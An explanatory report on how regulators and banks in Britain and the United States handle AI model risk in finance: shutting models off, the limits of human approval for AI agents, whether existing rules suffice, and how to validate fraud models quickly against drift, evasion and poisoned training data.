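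Switching off a model is usually simpler for a trading firm, because the firm can stop placing orders once its losses reach a limit, though it may still hold shares that it needs to sell. If ten firms use similar limits, a sharp fall in prices could make them all stop buying at once, so a fallback that protects each firm may make the fall worse.

### Human approval and responsibility

Supervisors are becoming less confident in requiring an employee's approval, a common response to doubts about a model. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international group of financial authorities, think it matters more that someone has overall accountability. The trade publication Hedgeweek reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, expects constant human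 oversight to become harder to maintain and has suggested that AI agents may need their own rules.

Some firms already face this difficulty. In the 2026 survey, 46% of firms that completed the full questionnaire had agents that could act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval only for certain actions.

Accountability helps determine who pays and who must fix the problem, but it does not stop the next payment. It also depends on good records. According to Business Quarter, the FPC has pointed out that firms will need to know which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was permitted to do. The question of who should compensate customers when an agent makes a mistake remains unsettled.

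### Whether the existing rules are enough

Many firms have seen little need for new rules. TLT's *The Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI* reports that respondents to a 2022 consultation broadly found nothing in the existing British rules that prevented safe use of AI. That finding does not show that the rules would catch a bad model.

British MPs have made the opposite complaint, that the authorities are too passive. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected their description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". In the United States, the American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the April guidance leaves bankers to work out for themselves much of the answer on AI, especially agents.

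The firms' position is fairly convincing for drift. Testing on later records, monitoring outcomes and recalibrating are the right responses to a changing economy, and the American guidance covers all three. The position is much less convincing for evasion, because a bank can follow every step without ever testing its model on an altered application. Validating one bank's model also does not show how many other banks depend on it. The FSB's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, to which the Bank contributed, also deal largely with management inside each firm.

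A more practical objection is that validation can be too slow. If a bank retrains its fraud model every two weeks but its validators need six weeks to approve a new version, thieves would always face a model at least six weeks out of date. The American agencies accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validation is complete, provided that it limits the model's use, monitors it more closely or finds another suitable control.

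A bank could also have its validators approve the retraining method in advance, then run automatic checks on each new version. Those checks would have to include disguised frauds and some older payments with well-established labels. A model trained on poisoned records can look accurate on recent payments, because the test data may contain the same false labels.
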